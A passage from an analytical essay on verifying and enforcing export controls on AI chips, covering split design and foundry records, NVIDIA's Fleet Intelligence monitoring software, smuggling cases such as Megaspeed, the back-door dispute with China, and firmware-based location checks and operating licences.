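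If states don't trust a chip's features, Baker and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices that both sides have vetted, such as power meters or taps on network cables, and encouraging whistleblowers. These devices have supply chains too, but the devices can be simple, and the inspecting side can make some of them itself. If the two sides can't agree on any method of monitoring, Barnett expects them to fall back on cruder measures. Each could let the other see everything that runs on its chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power.

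The supply-chain objection is therefore strong against a treaty that relies only on signatures from the chips, but much weaker against export controls. When the United States wants to know whether an NVIDIA GPU is still in Malaysia, it mainly distrusts the GPU's owner. It can inspect NVIDIA's design and ask TSMC for records, and neither company has much reason to help a smuggler.

### Records at two firms or at one

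When NVIDIA orders chips from TSMC, each company keeps its own records. NVIDIA has the source code, the original layout, its orders and its list of registered keys. TSMC has the layout it received, the masks and the number of wafers it processed. Test and packaging contractors may hold a third set. If Intel designs, makes and tests a chip, Intel holds all of these records.

A laboratory needs a reference layout to compare with its images of the chip, and a dishonest designer could supply a false one. If NVIDIA and TSMC each supply a copy and the copies match, the laboratory has better reason to believe that the factory used that file. For a chip that Intel both designs and makes, the laboratory would have to rely on Intel's internal archive, or on a fingerprint of the file that Intel had given the regulator before production began.

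Keeping records at two companies also makes it harder to hide working chips among the rejects. Suppose a factory prints two million copies of a large AI chip and reports that half of them work. The designer registers one million keys, which matches the report. If 52% actually worked, 40,000 good chips would be missing from the records. An inspector who counted every wafer correctly could still miss them, because a difference of two percentage points is well within the range a factory might plausibly report.

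NVIDIA and TSMC both have commercial reasons to measure this proportion, known as the yield, accurately. NVIDIA wants as many working chips as possible for its money, and TSMC needs the figure to improve its process. To hide 40,000 chips, they would have to falsify two sets of data in the same way, whereas Intel would have to falsify only its own. Aarne and Petrie recommend sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. This would help with either kind of manufacturer, because inspectors could count the rejects and test a sample to confirm that they were defective.

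Comparing a designer's records with its foundry's helps inspectors only if the two companies are independent. A government that could give secret orders to both could make their records agree. This is a serious concern with Huawei and SMIC, which both answer to the Chinese government, so American inspectors would gain little from their being separate companies. NVIDIA and TSMC are headquartered under different governments, which makes a coordinated deception harder, though China might still suspect the US government of being able to arrange one.

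Divided production also makes it harder to arrange visits. A treaty inspector who wanted to follow an NVIDIA chip from design to final test might need permission from the United States, Taiwan and whichever country hosts the test contractor. Needing Taiwan's permission could be a severe obstacle, because Beijing claims the island as part of China and doesn't recognise its government. An Intel chip made entirely in the United States would be simpler to inspect, since one government could open every site. Chinese inspectors would then have better access to the factory but only one company's records to check against what they saw.

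## How much can the designer enforce after the chip is sold?

Inspectors can confirm that a chip left the factory with a working governance feature, but the owner may later want to remove it. TSMC has no further role by then. NVIDIA still writes the chip's firmware and drivers, runs the servers that confirm the chip's identity, helps customers keep it running, and decides who can buy more. This gives NVIDIA a lot of power over customers that need its help or its next generation of GPUs, but very little over someone who already has the chips and wants nothing else.

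### What NVIDIA still controls

Signed firmware is a good way to protect features a chip had when it was sold, but a poor way to add new ones. An H100 starts only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so an owner can't simply write a version without the location check. But if NVIDIA released firmware with a new check, an owner could keep using the old version, which is also signed, and the GPU would still work.

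Drivers, the programs that let a computer's operating system use the GPU, are a little more useful for adding features after the sale. New AI software often needs a recent driver, so NVIDIA could put a check in the driver and wait for customers to upgrade. However, an owner content with older software could delay upgrading for years. A skilled owner might also alter the driver, because it runs on the host computer rather than inside the GPU.

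NVIDIA could also set its attestation server to reject any GPU it believed had been smuggled. This would hurt a cloud company whose customers upload private data only to GPUs that pass attestation, but it wouldn't affect a laboratory training its own models in a hidden data centre, because nobody there needs proof that the GPUs are genuine.

Losing NVIDIA's support probably makes a smuggled cluster less reliable and more expensive to operate, but it hasn't stopped people from buying the chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told shareholders in June 2026 that large AI data centres need "trusted hardware, software, networking, and continuing support", and that building one from smuggled products was a dead end, according to The Next Web (2026). The size of the smuggling trade suggests otherwise, since buyers would be unlikely to spend this much on machines they couldn't run. Transformer's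 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites press investigations that found vendors in Shenzhen openly selling H100s, and $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips reaching China in three months. In November 2026, Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had shipped the Blackwell servers that were reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia.

Refusing further sales is NVIDIA's strongest option while its GPUs are scarce. The company has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their computing to non-Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). It also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (Lowyat.NET, *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures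 With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). NVIDIA could do all this without asking TSMC to change the chips.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring software, was optional at first. In December 2025 TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated an optional update that estimated a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. The company planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older ones. In its announcement that month, NVIDIA hardly mentioned location and described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres avoid breakdowns and wasted electricity. An early-access programme apparently offered the same service under the name GPU Health.

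NVIDIA made the software generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, but was reluctant to present it as a defence against smuggling. When *MIT Technology Review* asked in October whether the software could serve that purpose, NVIDIA didn't answer directly and called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

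NVIDIA's position changed within weeks. In November, Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in South-East Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so the company was rewarding enrolment with access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware added that NVIDIA hadn't made clear whether existing partners would have to enrol too, and that everyone else could still decline.

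On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, which would let them show the identity and location of their GPUs in Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the hardware was still there, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Three days later, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence to a Senate committee as a way to detect and prevent chip smuggling.

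The announcement left out most of what a regulator would want to know. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor the method it would use to establish location during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to a neocloud that refused to comply, but NVIDIA has not publicly committed to this.

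Some customers may adopt the software without being threatened. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a regional hub in Malaysia. He says his company will gladly adopt the software if promising to do so helps its customers get approval for GPUs. The new export rules of November 2026 require a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, so a seller there has good reason to reassure the US government.

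### What the software reports

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to NVIDIA's documentation (2026), the agent collects each GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, workload and errors, along with the state of the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It uses less than 1% of the server's processor time. It can read data but can't change any settings, so it can't slow or stop a GPU.

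The agent normally sends these readings to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. It can also work offline and write them to a local file. On newer chips, the service runs an attestation check every day or whenever the customer asks, and shows the result on the dashboard.

NVIDIA stated in May that attestation in Fleet Intelligence works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two most recent generations, but not on Hopper. This is a serious gap, because the H100 is a Hopper chip and has been smuggled in large numbers. The H100 has a suitable key, so the limitation is in the service, not the chip. Until NVIDIA adds support, a report about an H100 depends on a software agent that the customer controls. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can check what it does, but a dishonest customer could modify the code to keep reporting GPUs that the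 customer had already sold.

It's also unclear how the software determines where a GPU is. In NVIDIA's description from May, the software groups servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them, and there is no mention of a timing test. Auditors who relied on those zones would be taking the customer's word, whereas the delay measurements reported in December 2025 would give them physical evidence. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would easily be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring warehouses.

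Accounts differ on who receives the information. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. But NVIDIA manages the cloud service that receives the agent's readings, and says it collects anonymous data on faults from all customers. The most likely explanation is that the data is stored on NVIDIA's servers but belongs to the customer's account, and NVIDIA has agreed not to search it for missing chips. If so, NVIDIA could make the tool much more useful against smuggling by changing the terms of service, without changing the software.

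Even an accurate location doesn't reveal who is using a GPU. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will correctly show that the chip hasn't moved. To address this, NVIDIA has begun asking cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies won't use their chips remotely, according to CNBC's reporting in World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

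### How many GPUs are covered?

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company didn't compare this with the total in use, but its sales give a rough idea. The forecast that Parameter reported for NVIDIA's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, was $213 billion. Suppose that half of this paid for data-centre GPUs at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues cite for an H100:

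GPUs sold in one year = ($213 billion × 50%) ÷ $30,000 = 3.55 million

share covered = 100,000 ÷ 3.55 million = 2.8%

Both the 50% and the single price are assumptions. Newer GPUs cost more than an H100, but even at $60,000 each, the share would be 5.6%. The calculation also leaves out the GPUs NVIDIA sold in other years, so the share of its installed GPUs is probably lower than 3%.

The share could be even lower among companies that might smuggle chips. Lambda, an American cloud company, is one of the tool's best-known early users, and the new requirement doesn't apply to it. Coverage should rise once foreign neoclouds have to enrol, but NVIDIA has set no public target.

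### Megaspeed and the limits of refusing sales

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows what NVIDIA can do about a customer it no longer trusts. C4ADS, a nonprofit, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. On the assumptions above, that would be about 77,000 GPUs, nearly as many as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide. American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating the company over suspected diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling.

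NVIDIA sent people to check, but Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Huang explained that NVIDIA's GPUs usually reach a data centre inside finished computers, which often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. He told the senators that NVIDIA eventually began to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want every box examined, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports. NVIDIA's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, in June 2025 according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

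This was a real sanction against a very large buyer, and NVIDIA imposed it without a court order or any new technology. But it affected only future purchases. NVIDIA could not get into the remaining boxes or disable the GPUs inside them. In November 2026 Huang had said that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with the blocked inspections, unless the count covered only GPUs that Megaspeed had already installed.

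Fleet Intelligence wouldn't have settled the matter, because an unpowered GPU in a box sends no readings. NVIDIA could partly fix this by requiring every GPU to report within, say, 60 days of delivery. A customer whose construction is delayed could ask for an extension and let an inspector open the boxes.

The software would be more useful against dummy servers. US prosecutors have accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA-powered servers to China, partly by leaving dummy server shells for inspectors to find. A dummy can fool an inspector who counts boxes, but it would fail the software's check because it can't sign a challenge with a GPU's private key.

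Whether the threat of lost sales deters a customer depends on how much future business the customer expects. Leaving aside fines and prison, diverting chips is a bad bet for the customer if

p × V > G

where p is the chance that NVIDIA finds out, V is the profit the customer expects from future NVIDIA chips, and G is the extra profit from diverting the ones it has. Suppose a neocloud could gain $20 million by diverting a shipment but expects $100 million from future purchases. It would lose on average if NVIDIA had more than a 20% chance of catching it. For a shell company that plans to buy once and disappear, V is zero, and no chance of detection is high enough.

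Huang's explanation of the smuggling points to the same weakness. He told the senators that the diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In the case of the Shanghai servers, NVIDIA supplied GPUs to Gigabyte, Gigabyte shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer, and someone then got them to China. NVIDIA has plenty of leverage over Gigabyte, which needs GPUs to stay in business, but NVIDIA may have had no contract with the last company to own the servers legally.

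NVIDIA could require each buyer to pass the Fleet Intelligence condition on to the next, and hold its direct customer responsible if a later buyer broke it. Gigabyte would then have a reason to check on its own customers. Huang also told the senators that no company can stop smuggling alone, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. His point is fair, but it doesn't explain why NVIDIA waited until November 2026 to make software enrolment a condition of sale.

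### The dispute over back doors

In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip, alleging back doors (hidden ways into a system for someone other than its owner) and kill switches (means of disabling it remotely). *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulators relied on American AI experts, who had supposedly "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

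No public evidence shows that the H20 had a kill switch, but the suspicion had some basis. Before the Chip Security Act reached Congress, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper licence. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably wonder whether NVIDIA had already started work on such features.

NVIDIA replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software that December, and added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology.

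The risk of hacking is a good argument against kill switches, because anyone who stole the signing key or broke into the licence server might be able to shut down thousands of data centres at once. It is much less convincing against location checks, which, as Transformer points out, need neither a back door nor a kill switch. A hacker who took over a landmark server could falsify a measurement but couldn't turn anything off.

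NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence to calm these fears. The customer installs the agent and can read its source code to confirm that it never alters the GPU. But a foreign government can't learn from that code what is in the GPU's own firmware, or what NVIDIA might put there in a later update. To be sure of both, the government would need access to the firmware and some control over future versions, much as Aarne and Petrie propose for a treaty.

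Suspicion could lead governments to tell companies not to buy NVIDIA's chips, or lead customers to buy the chips but refuse the software. The first is a real possibility in China. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow exports of the H200 there, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. But a location check is meant to keep chips out of China, so it isn't needed on chips that the United States has agreed to sell there. Commerce could exempt those chips, which would remove much of the reason for the dispute.

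Buyers elsewhere matter more, and there is little sign so far that they are leaving. Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose more about which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. Rudometkin complained about delays and "vilifying an entire region", not spying. Huawei is the main alternative, and in September 2025 Transformer judged it still far behind in quality and scale. If its chips catch up, governments that now tolerate NVIDIA's software may become less willing to do so.

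### Does the software pass the persistence test?

A customer-installed tool fails the persistence test in its strict sense, because the owner can uninstall the agent and the GPU will run exactly as before. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the original version was unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline to join.

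Making reporting compulsory is still a considerable improvement, because a missing report then gives inspectors a reason to ask about the chip. Suppose NVIDIA delivers 10,000 GPUs to a neocloud and 9,700 of them report. Some of the other 300 may be broken or in storage, but an inspector has their serial numbers and can ask about them. This works only if NVIDIA or Commerce compares the reports with delivery records, and only while the customer fears losing something. The requirement lasts as long as the business relationship, which may be much shorter than the life of the chip.

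A feature built into the GPU would rely less on the customer's cooperation. How much less depends on whether the feature can only report or can also stop the chip.

| What the owner does | Fleet Intelligence, if compulsory | Location check in the GPU's signed firmware | Operating licence in the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the software | Reports stop and the GPU keeps running | The owner can't easily remove the check | The owner can't easily remove the licence check |
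| Sends false reports | Fairly easy on Hopper, harder on newer chips | Requires the GPU's private key or a flaw in its firmware | Doesn't help without a valid licence |
| Takes the GPU to China and keeps it offline | Reports stop and the GPU keeps running | Reports stop and the GPU keeps running | The GPU stops when the licence expires |

Moving the location check from the server into the GPU's firmware would mainly prevent false location reports. It would cost NVIDIA little because its recent chips already have the keys. Transformer cites estimates from IAPS that the change could take as little as six months and that the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5–12.5 million a year. The owner could still avoid the check by unplugging the network cable, because the GPU would keep working.

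Only a limit on the chip's operation can constrain an owner who no longer needs anything from NVIDIA. If the chip needed a renewable licence to run, the issuer could require it to send a fast, signed reply from a permitted location before each renewal. A GPU in a hidden Chinese data centre would then stop working when its licence expired, as would one resold by a shell company that has since vanished. According to Bot Mutiny, Foster plans to introduce a bill along these lines in 2027, which would require a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

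Choosing the length of the licence would be difficult. A 90-day licence could give a smuggler almost three months of computing after the last renewal, while a one-day licence would shut down honest data centres whenever the issuer's servers failed for more than a day. Such a failure would be less disastrous if an expired licence slowed the chip instead of stopping it. Either design would be hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's public position that its chips should not have kill switches, and would give foreign buyers much better grounds for suspicion than they have now.

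NVIDIA would not need TSMC's help to add a licence to GPUs it has not yet shipped, but the owners of the millions already in use could refuse the new firmware.
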